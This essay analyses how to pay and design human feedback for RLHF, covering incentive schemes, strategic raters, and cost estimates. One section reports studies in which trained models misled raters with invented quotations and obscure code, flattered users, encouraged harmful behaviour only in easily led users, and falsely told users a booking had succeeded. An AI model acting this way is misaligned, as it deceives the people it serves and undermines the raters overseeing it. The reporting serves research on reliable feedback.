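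Honest raters do better. If 60% of the recordings are good, a rater who is right 80% of the time says "good" about 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of them. Their answers to two different items agree with probability 0.56² + 0.44² = 0.507, and the average score is

0.68 − 0.507 = 0.173

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest work by everyone is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no rater can gain by being the only one to change their behaviour. They also proved that no other equilibrium pays raters more.

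The buyer still has to decide how much a point is worth. If a careful judgement costs 4 cents of effort, as in the last section's bonus example, a point must be worth at least 0.04 / 0.173 = 23 cents. A batch of 50 items then pays a careful rater $2 on average, but the total depends heavily on luck. When the buyer uses one pair of other items for each subtraction, every item scores −1, 0 or 1, and about 3% of careful raters would finish the batch with a negative total. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to each score so that no payment is negative. At 23 cents a point, this would raise the average pay for a careful judgement from 4 cents to 27, but a careless rater would get 23 cents without making any effort.

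The proof assumes that each item has two possible answers, one of them right, and that people who try will find the right one more than half the time. Raters must not know who their partners are or be able to pick out the harder items in advance. The rule also needs at least two raters per item. For most of its InstructGPT comparisons, OpenAI paid only one contractor per comparison, so it would have had to buy more judgements to use the rule.

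### Equilibria that remain

Everyone answering at random, or always giving the same answer, is still an equilibrium. It pays nothing, but a rater who starts working while the others don't gains nothing either. If everyone judges carefully and then reports the opposite, they score 0.173, the same as if they were honest. Dasgupta and Ghosh think this is unlikely because it would be unnatural and risky.

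They propose adding some trusted raters who always report honestly. The buyer doesn't need to know which raters these are, and the proof holds however few there are. But the proof doesn't specify the size of the payments, which must be large if there are few trusted raters. If everyone else always answers "good" and a rater's partner is a trusted rater 5% of the time, careful work earns only 0.05 × 0.173 = 0.0086 points per item. To cover 4 cents of effort, a point would have to be worth about $4.63 instead of 23 cents, although the buyer could presumably lower that rate once most people were working carefully.

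A more serious problem comes from the assumption that raters who make no effort learn nothing about the item. Raters can see at a glance which of two answers is longer. If they all choose the longer one, and it is on the left half the time, their choices match on every shared item but only half the time on different items. They score 0.5, and none of them would gain by starting to read the answers. Honest raters who are right 80% of the time would score 0.18.

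Zhang and colleagues guard against copying from an AI model by doing the subtraction only among questions to which the model gave the same answer. A buyer could deal with length the same way, by comparing only pairs in which the longer answer is on the same side. But this works only for shortcuts the buyer has thought of.

The rule is also unsuitable for questions of taste. Suppose that 70% of players always prefer a cautious companion, 30% always prefer an aggressive one, and the screen shows the two companions in random order. A player in the majority agrees with a random partner 70% of the time on a shared item and 50% of the time on different items, so they score the difference, 0.2. An honest player in the minority scores −0.2, but could score 0.2 by pretending to prefer the cautious companion.

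Researchers have continued to work on the unwanted equilibria. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) is an attempt to make honesty the best choice whatever the other raters do. Others, including Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown in a 2016 paper subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", doubt that such payments help a buyer who can check even a few answers.

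### Peer prediction

Rules that use other raters' reports to make honesty pay are known as peer prediction, after the method that Miller and colleagues had proposed nine years before Dasgupta and Ghosh. A rater in their scheme gives only an opinion of the item. The buyer uses it to forecast what another rater will say, and pays according to how good the forecast turns out to be. One way to score the forecast is

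score = ln(probability that the forecast gave to the other rater's actual report)

In Miller and colleagues' example, half of all products are high quality. Raters have a good experience with 85% of these and with 45% of the rest. The chance that the next rater will report a good experience is 71% if the previous rater reported a good one and 54% if the previous rater reported a bad one.

| First rater's report | Forecast that the second says "good" | Score if the second says "good" | Score if the second says "bad" |
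|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Bad | 54% | −0.62 | −0.78 |

A rater who has had a bad experience still thinks the next person will probably say "good". If raters were paid simply for agreeing, this rater would lie. Here, an honest "bad" earns an average of 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.78) = −0.69, while a false "good" earns −0.75. The false report earns less because it makes the forecast too confident, and the penalty is large when the forecast is wrong.

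Under the main theorem, some set of payments makes honesty a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a rater who lies while the others are honest can expect to earn less. For this to work, different experiences must lead a rater to expect different reports from the next rater, which is almost always true. Raters don't have to calculate anything, but they must trust the buyer to calculate the payments properly. The buyer can scale the scores or add a constant without changing which report is best for the rater, and can pay in money, discounts or privileges. Miller and colleagues give the example of the website Slashdot, where users with enough "karma points" can rate other people's posts. A game studio could presumably pay in its in-game currency.

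But the incentive can be weak. In this example, honest work scores −0.632 on average, and always saying "good" while others are honest scores −0.656. The gap is only 0.024 points, so the buyer would have to make each point worth about $1.66 to cover 4 cents of effort. The pay for a single "good" report would then vary by $1.50 depending on what the other rater said.

The buyer also needs to know all the probabilities in the example. A shopping site might estimate them from years of reviews, but an agent in training keeps changing, so estimates from last month's recordings may be wrong. The method doesn't stop raters from settling on one answer either. If everyone always says "good", each scores −0.34, better than the −0.63 they would get from honest work. Dasgupta and Ghosh cite this weakness as a reason for their own rule.

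### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Drazen Prelec published another solution in 2004, in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*. The buyer doesn't need to know the probabilities in advance, because each rater answers two questions. One asks for the rater's own opinion, and the other asks what share of people will give each answer. The score for an opinion is

ln(actual share who gave that answer / average predicted share)

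where the average is a geometric mean. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose players predict that 20% will prefer the aggressive companion, but 30% do. Those who chose it score ln(0.3 / 0.2) = 0.41. Those who chose the cautious one score ln(0.7 / 0.8) = −0.13, even though they are the majority. The method rewards answers that are more common than people expected, so unlike payment for agreement, it doesn't automatically penalize a minority.

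Honesty pays because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A player who likes the aggressive companion will tend to think it more popular than others realise, and will therefore expect that answer to score well. Prelec's main result is that honest answers form an equilibrium, which Dasgupta and Ghosh describe as the one with the highest reward. But this result requires many people to answer each question, and they must start with the same beliefs about the population. A later version works with small groups, but it lets everyone earn the maximum by giving the same answer.

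Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method on real people in several studies, mainly by asking whether they recognised something. This evidence is of limited use here because people normally know whether they recognise a name, while someone comparing two agents may have to form an opinion on the spot, which takes effort. Prelec's laboratory at MIT has applied the method to artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasts, which are somewhat closer to judging an agent.

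The extra question would be a nuisance in a mobile game, because predicting everyone else's answers could easily take longer than making the comparison. The method is probably better suited to a few important questions about how an agent should behave than to thousands of routine comparisons.

### Raters who want to change the result

These payment rules assume that raters care about their pay and effort but not about what the agent learns. But players who will play against the agent may care a great deal. A few cents for honest answers would not stop an alliance from lying if it stood to gain territory from a badly trained opponent.

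How much such people can achieve depends on how the developer combines their answers. Suppose five players say how aggressive a companion should be, from 0 to 100. They want 20, 30, 40, 60 and 70, and each is happier the closer the result is to their own number.

| What the players report | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 44 | 40 |
| The player who wants 70 says 100 | 50 | 40 |
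| The player who wants 60 also says 100 | 58 | 40 |

If the developer uses the average, players can shift it in their favor by exaggerating. The other three players can respond by saying 0, which brings the average back to 40. The developer would then see two groups of extreme answers and could not tell that most of the players were moderate.

If the result is the median, here 40, the player who wants 70 gains nothing by reporting 100. The player could only change the result by reporting a number below 40, which might lower it. But the median doesn't protect against fake accounts. If the same player opens two more accounts and reports 100 from both, the median rises from 40 to 60.

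A rater who makes comparisons can't report a number, but can still exaggerate a preference by choosing the same option too consistently. For example, someone who would honestly choose the aggressive companion 70% of the time could choose it 99% of the time, which increases the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula from 0.85 to 4.6.

Another tactic is to vote against a strong rival. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that standard RLHF in effect uses the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many comparisons it wins. Suppose three raters prefer A to B to C, and two prefer B to A to C. If everyone is honest, A wins eight comparisons and B wins seven. If the two supporters of B falsely say they prefer C to A, A drops to six and B wins.

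### The cost of a strategyproof method

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that two recent RLHF methods for people with different preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the rater claims to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. For instance, a player might pretend to love red armour because the agent they secretly want is the only one that has it.

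They then proved that, without further assumptions, any method that prevents this completely (a "strategyproof" method) will in the worst case achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, according to which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

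Both kinds of rule can leave raters far less satisfied than they could be. Suppose one of ten raters gets a satisfaction of 1 from an aggressive agent and 0.99 from a cautious one, while the other nine get 0 from the aggressive agent and 1 from the cautious one. A rule that always follows the first rater gives an average satisfaction of 0.1, when the cautious agent would give 0.999. A rule that only considers two fixed options does just as badly if everyone dislikes both. Following a randomly chosen rater doesn't solve the problem, because each rater may have a different favourite that everyone else hates, even when a compromise would make all of them nearly as happy as their favourite.

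These are worst cases, and a method that allows small gains from lying can do much better. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed one that works as follows:

1. It estimates from each rater's comparisons how much weight that rater gives to each feature of the agent's behaviour, such as speed or caution.
2. It calculates a range of plausible weights for each rater, since the estimates are uncertain.
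3. It takes the median weight for each feature across all raters.
4. It chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights in the plausible range.

The most that a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the limit. If the comparisons cover the possible behaviours well, the loss in average satisfaction is at most roughly

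a / √k + b × k / √n

where a and b depend on the features and the data. The first part comes from using medians instead of averages, and shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second comes from uncertainty about each rater's weights, and adding raters makes it larger. To halve both parts, the developer would need four times as many raters and 64 times as many comparisons from each, or 256 times as many in total. This is a guarantee for bad cases, so in practice a developer might need far fewer.

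The method also requires the developer to be able to adjust each feature independently, which seems unrealistic for many agents. A more thorough research assistant will usually be slower, and a spacecraft that lands more gently may use more fuel. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, and their results are entirely theoretical. Strategyproofness is defined for one rater acting alone, so it offers no protection against raters who coordinate their lies.

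### Charging groups that share a model

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoided payments, which they consider impractical in many real applications. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses payments, but the groups that supply the preferences pay instead of being paid. Several groups, such as the departments of a company or hospitals in the same city, pay a provider to train one language model for all of them. Each group reports its size and supplies a reward model that represents its preferences. The provider trains the model to maximise the groups' total satisfaction, with a penalty for changing the original model too much.

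If the groups pay nothing, they can usually gain by misreporting their preferences. A group can pretend to like its least favourite answer even less than it does, which makes the trained model produce that answer less often. Sun and colleagues therefore adapt a standard scheme from auction theory, called VCG after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, in which each group pays for the loss its participation causes the others.

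Suppose a company can have either a thorough assistant or a fast one. The thorough one is worth $50,000 to the legal department, while the fast one is worth $30,000 to sales and $10,000 to customer support. The company chooses the thorough one because its total value is higher, at $50,000 compared with $40,000. Without the legal department, the other two would have had the fast assistant, so the legal department pays the $40,000 they lose and is still $10,000 better off, while sales and support pay nothing.

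If sales claims that the fast assistant is worth $60,000, the fast assistant wins by $70,000 to $50,000, but sales has to pay for its effect on the others. Without sales, they would have had the thorough assistant, worth $50,000 to them. Now they have the fast one, worth $10,000 to them, so sales pays the $40,000 difference. The fast assistant is worth only $30,000 to sales, so sales would have done better to be honest.

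This approach needn't reduce the quality of the model, because the provider can still train the one that maximises total satisfaction. But the groups have to make payments, and the provider needs more computing. Calculating the exact charges means training the model again without each group in turn, so ten groups require eleven training runs. The provider can save computing by using versions saved during the main run, but this no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the guarantee, but the provider may then owe a group money. For the most common training rules, Sun and colleagues proved that no scheme that guarantees honesty can charge less without sometimes paying groups.

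The researchers tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, a fairly small language model from Meta. In one test, one group cared about harmlessness and the other about humour, and in another the groups cared about different qualities of a summary. To save computing, they blended models already trained for each preference. Without the charges, a group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group, but with them it always did best by telling the truth. But the groups were reward models following a few fixed strategies, so the tests don't show whether people would understand the charges or find a way around them.

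This scheme would be difficult to use with a game's players. A studio could charge an alliance in the game's currency for its influence on an agent, but wealthy players might gladly pay a charge that beginners could not afford. The scheme treats willingness to pay as a measure of how much someone cares, which is more reasonable for departments of one company than for players with very different levels of wealth.

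### Evidence of strategic reporting

People do misreport when they gain from it, as some EVE Online players did, but those players were not trying to change the scientists' results. Neither paper on raters with a stake in the result shows that people lie to steer a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that they do, and Sun and colleagues simulate it. The studies of Arena's leaderboard measured how much damage bad votes could do, not how often people vote dishonestly.

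The risk probably varies a lot between the groups of raters in the earlier sections. Contractors who compare answers for a chatbot they will never use have little reason to steer it. Professionals who fear that an agent will replace them have more reason, and so do players who will have to compete with one. Exaggeration would be hard to detect from the answers alone, because a rater who exaggerates looks the same as one with strong opinions. A studio could learn more by telling only half of its players, chosen at random, that they will meet the agent they are training. If that half gave more extreme answers, that would be some evidence of exaggeration, although those players might just be taking the task more seriously.

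## Agents that learn to please or mislead their raters

The reward can be bad even if every rater is careful, honest and indifferent to how the agent turns out. Training rewards the agent for what raters approve, and raters can only object to faults they notice.

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The raters approve those 60, along with 10 wrong answers whose errors they miss, and reject the other 30. The agent could get all 100 approved by correcting the 30 rejected answers, which would make 90 right. It could also get all 100 approved by making the errors in those 30 too hard for the raters to spot, which would leave only 60 right. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will tend to produce whichever is easier to learn.

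This matters little in Pong, where anyone can see whether the paddle hit the ball, but more when an answer takes much longer to check than to read. In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, called the reward model "just a vibe check", in a remark reposted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Karpathy argued that it measures what looks good to people rather than whether the problem is solved, and that a model soon learns to game it. He also thought nobody had convincingly shown reinforcement learning with a real objective on open-ended tasks at scale. Automatic checks have since provided such an objective for much of maths and code, but the reward for summarising an article or telling a joke, two of his examples, still depends on somebody's opinion.

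### An experiment with paid raters

A month later, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens to people who are paid to get the answer right. They used two tasks with known correct answers and compared each model before and after training.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right, earning $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had already dismissed candidates who agreed blindly with the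 model, were careless or seemed to be using ChatGPT.

The researchers trained one version of the reading model with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two easiest tests, which roughly imitated how the students checked them.

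| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first case, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

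The raters worked at least as hard on the trained model's answers as on the untrained model's. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs were so hard to follow that the programmers had to rely on their tests. One program passed every test that a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. In the reading task, the trained model invented statistics and quotations that raters found convincing, whereas the untrained model's inventions were often irrelevant or contradicted its own answer.

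In the programming task, raters also stated their confidence. Those who claimed to be certain earned $9 if they were right and still earned $1 if they were wrong. Someone with a 50% chance of being right could expect $5 from claiming to be certain, $3 from claiming 75% confidence and $2 from admitting they were unsure. The scheme paid people to sound surer than they were, as the researchers partly intended, so their stated confidence means little. The same scheme applied to both versions of the model, so it doesn't explain why the raters' error rate rose.

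### Objections to the design

The more serious doubts concern how the models were trained. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique in the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, found that the training code cut the reading passages to a few hundred tokens, when the average passage has about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the passage. Neither it nor the model being trained could tell which answer was right, so the model could only learn to sound convincing. When the critics reran the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

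They then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

The original paper's first author told the critics that the limited information was deliberate, since people who evaluate models often lack the full text too. This is only partly convincing, because the paper doesn't mention this reason and its own raters did have the passage. But they had only three minutes, and 5,000 tokens would take about 16 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so they could not have read much of it.

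The critique also has gaps. It reran only one of the three set-ups and used no human raters, so we don't know whether people would have noticed the errors in the 28% of answers that were still wrong. The critique affects the programming result less, since the code cut short only about a third of the problems, but the reward in that set-up was a crude stand-in for human judgement.

The experiment is good evidence that answers optimised to sound right can fool paid, attentive people, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces such answers, particularly as its models had about 7 billion parameters and are now well out of date. Both sides' results fit the explanation that the outcome depended on whether the reward came from a source that could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Training made answers more accurate when the critics gave the reward model the passage,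 and also when Wen and colleagues trained directly on correct answers. In the latter case, raters also accepted far fewer extra errors.

### Thumbs, hearts and a withdrawn update

The best-known failure outside a laboratory involved unpaid users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

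OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no separate tests of each change, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

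Before its release, the update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it gave the users' feedback more weight than the testers' and released the update.

Meta ran a more controlled test of the same idea. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot partly on the heart emoji users can add to its messages. Their reward model predicted users' reactions very well. Its scores for ten earlier models had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts each received. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight in training received 28% more of them. It also became more bubbly, and some versions learned to end messages with "Bye! Sending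 Love!", because people often give a heart when they say goodbye. Most users expressed no opinion, and only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so a 28% rise means roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

A mild taste for agreement is enough to cause trouble. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of existing preference data, in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out how training enlarges such a bias. The basic effect is visible in a standard formula. Developers usually penalise a model for departing from its original behaviour, and if β is the strength of that penalty, the best trade-off is

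new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

Suppose 55% of raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user, a reward gap of 0.20, and the model originally agreed half the time. With a light penalty of 0.1, the model will end up agreeing 88% of the time.

### Singling out users who are easily led

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When all of these users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful behavior.

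The researchers then made only 2% of the users reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the rest sensible advice. To see why so few users are enough, suppose each user scores an answer 1 or −1. Sensible advice for everyone averages 0.96, because it displeases two users in 100. Encouraging only those two raises the average to 1. The gain is tiny, but training can still favor it because no other user's score falls.

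The chatbot could tell users apart because each conversation came with a description of the person. For the 2%, the description suggested that the person was gullible or dependent on the therapist, although the effect persisted when the researchers removed these hints. The chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. No real people took part, which is an obvious weakness, but the result depends only on the modest assumption that a small minority of users reward bad advice.

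### What payment would have changed

Payment can make raters try harder, but lack of effort wasn't the problem in either case. Wen and colleagues' raters worked hard and had money at stake. OpenAI's users presumably meant their thumbs up, and paying them for each one would have brought in careless clicks without making them like agreeable answers any less.

Hiring separate raters could have helped more. A developer can ask them about a representative sample of messages, whereas hearts come only from the few users who choose to give one. It can also instruct raters to mark down flattery, which they may find easier when the flattery is meant for someone else. However, OpenAI already had paid experts who had doubts, and hiring more would have made no difference unless the company had been willing to act on what they said.

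Williams and colleagues point out another advantage of hired raters, which is that the model normally knows nothing about them. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't adapt to one person's weaknesses. This protection disappears when raters hold the conversation themselves, as they did at Yupp. It would also be weak in an online game, even if players were paid in game currency, because an agent may meet the same player for months and see how they behave.

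### More time, and pay for finding faults

Wen and colleagues' raters used nearly all the time they had, so a longer limit might well have helped. The experiment didn't test one, and the researchers list this among their open questions. Better tools don't fully solve the problem, since the programmers could run the code and still approved faulty programs from the trained model.

The accuracy bonus, the closest thing here to pay for finding faults, doubled the fee for a correct decision on the reading task. Raters still got worse, though without a group on flat pay we can't tell whether they would have done even worse without the bonus. A true bounty would pay only for a fault the rater can demonstrate, and it might have to be large. Suppose half of all programs contain a bug, and ten more minutes of work would reveal it one time in five. The rater then has a 10% chance of earning the bounty.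 If those ten minutes are worth $5 to the rater, the bounty must be more than $50 to justify the work. Bounties suit programs better than arguments, because a rater can prove a bug with one input that makes the program fail, while it is much harder to prove that an argument is misleading.

### Help from another model

An AI model could read the whole passage in seconds and point out a false quotation. Researchers have had models write critiques, generate tests or debate each other in front of a human judge, but Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most of this work had not been tested on errors that training had made misleading. Raters may also defer to the model, as they did in the experiment where AI suggestions shifted people's labels without saving time.

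Williams and colleagues tested a related safeguard, in which a second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed harmful conversations before they could be used for training. This often reduced the harm, but it backfired with a travel assistant whose booking tool had failed. Without the filter, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, because users couldn't see the error and rewarded good news. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly weak model. A stronger one would probably catch more, but the agent would still earn reward by finding harmful behavior that the filter missed.

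### Judging after the result is known

Users would have rated the travel assistant differently at the airport. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested delayed ratings with a shopping chatbot. They trained one version on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a model had simulated what happened next, such as whether the television the customer bought had the resolution they needed. The simulation doesn't depend on the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by exaggerating.

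Another language model supplied the ratings for training, but 200 people from Prolific tried the finished chatbots. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements, and buyers could then return the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
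| Value of the decision (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings did not distinguish between the two chatbots, although one of them left customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is the strongest result for any of the remedies, because real people experienced the difference. But a shop is a favourable case, because the true features of every product were on record and the outcome was easy to simulate. Nobody has such a record for a business plan or a legal strategy, and the developer may have to wait months for the real outcome.

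People also don't always come to regret bad advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, found that some users sent partners or relatives messages Claude had drafted and regretted it immediately. Others came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of those users kept believing the theories. Both kinds of case were very rare, but a later rating would have caught only the regretted messages.

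For the same reason, it matters what a developer means by long-term satisfaction. Users coming back doesn't show that the advice was good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the failed update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Meta had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week, but training on hearts still produced the needless goodbyes.

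### Limits on training against one reward

A developer can also accept a flawed reward and train less hard on it. In the earlier example, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 would reduce how often the model agrees with users from 88% to 55%. But the penalty applies to every change in behaviour, so it would hold back real improvements just as much.

Mixing several rewards is a less blunt approach. Meta fixed the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and varied the weight on hearts. At a weight of 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell only slightly. At 0.3, hearts rose by 28% but helpfulness fell further, so Han and colleagues favoured the lower weight. Safety scores dropped by a similar amount in both versions, partly because users rarely reward a refusal, even a justified one. The helpfulness and safety scores came from reward models, however, which may have missed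 some of the harm. OpenAI's update also combined several rewards, and adding one more seems to have upset the balance between them.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a narrower correction, which keeps the trained model as close as possible to what it would otherwise have become while preventing it from agreeing with users more than it did before training. This should change the model less than a general penalty would. But the developer has to know which fault to look for and be able to measure it, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process until after the update failed.

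## What feedback costs and who would fund it

Giving raters more time, or asking them again once the outcome is known, makes every judgement more expensive. A developer can estimate the bill with a simple formula:

cost = judgements × raters per judgement × hours each × hourly wage × (1 + checking) × (1 + broker's fee)

Checking is the extra work on golden questions and repeated items, measured as a share of the ordinary work. The broker's fee is a share of what the raters receive.

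| | Short comparisons | Long agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Raters for each | 3 | 2 |
| Time per rater | 1 minute | 1 hour |
| Wage | $20 an hour | $150 an hour |
| Total work | 250 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Wages | $5,000 | $1.5 million |
| Plus 10% for checking | $5,500 | $1.65 million |
| Plus a broker's fee of one-third | $7,333 | $2.2 million |

The platform fee of one-third of raters' pay comes from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok that spent £234 on pay for Prolific raters and £77.92 on fees. Mercor's share seems to be similar.

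The first job would pay $1 in wages per comparison, which is close to published estimates. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites 50 cents to $1 for a human label. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30, calculated from an earlier project's crowd-work bill. Each of the three raters would earn 33 cents, slightly more than Yupp's usual maximum of 25 cents.

The second job costs 300 times as much, mainly because each judgement takes 60 times as long. It is also harder to budget for, because the bill rises by half if grading expected to take an hour takes 90 minutes. Producing new material can take even longer. AfterQuery, a broker that recruits experts, says the data laboratories now need takes a person eight hours to create. At $150 an hour, 5,000 such items would cost $6 million in wages.

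### How far one judgement goes

If an agent made a million attempts at long tasks during training, having two experts grade every attempt would cost $300 million in wages. A reward model trained on 5,000 graded attempts could score all of them, which would cut wages to $1.5 million, or $1.50 per attempt. In Rapidata's Lunar Lander experiment, each comparison supported about 2,300 training steps.

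The saving lasts only while the reward model accurately scores the agent's current behaviour, as the Pong agents trained on old comparisons showed. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, so an agent trained against it for long enough would probably apologise often.

Developers have no fixed schedule for buying new judgements. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for shifts in the scores, disagreement between different checkers, and answers with a very high reward but little independent support. A more direct test is to have people compare the latest agent with an earlier one, and to keep those judgements out of training. If the reward is still rising but people no longer prefer the newer agent, the reward model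 needs updating. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which training too hard against an imperfect reward model eventually made results worse, as measured by a better reward model.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compared several schedules for collecting feedback and training on it, using a nine-billion-parameter language model. One version collected all its comparisons at the start. Another retrained everything after each 25,600 comparisons, and a third made small updates after every 64. The most efficient version also updated after every 64, but it generated sixteen answers to each prompt and collected a comparison of the pair on which 100 small variants of the reward model disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched what the first version achieved with 200,000. At $1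 per comparison, that would save about $180,000.

A similar way of choosing questions did not reliably help the Atari team. The new result is more encouraging, but no people took part. A reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the ratings and was also used to evaluate the finished systems. The claim that a million comparisons could eventually be as useful as a billion is extrapolated from runs of at most 200,000.

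Constant updating also requires raters to be available throughout training. With 64 people working at once, 20,000 one-minute comparisons would take just over five hours. If each comparison took an expert an hour, 64 experts would need nearly eight working weeks. Training can also become unstable because, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the agent is learning from a reward that keeps changing. Asghari and colleagues found that performance collapsed after a while unless they added a small positive amount to every reward signal.

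*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proposes a cheaper way to refresh the reward model, by having it learn from the agent's new answers without new human labels. This may keep the reward model accurate for longer, but it probably can't reveal a fault that no rater has ever marked.

### Who has a reason to pay

AI laboratories can afford even a $2.2 million grading project. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and development. The grading project would be about 0.05% of that computing bill. The Decoder reports that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI forecast spending $500 million in one year on training data of all kinds, which would include much more than raters' pay.

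ddkang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, but compares human data only with the additional computing needed for post-training, the stage that follows learning to predict text. Both views can be right. *Balancing the Budget* describes training a small model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a processor that rents for $1.75 an hour. At the paper's own prices, human labels for those examples would cost $5,000 to $10,000. Feedback can therefore be nearly the whole cost of one training run and still be a small part of a laboratory's budget, most of which goes on experiments and much larger runs.

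Laboratories will mainly pay for feedback that improves something they can sell. Fortune (2024) reported that companies were already hiring doctors, lawyers and scientists to label data, at considerable expense. Laboratories have less commercial reason to pay for judgements in a language with few speakers.

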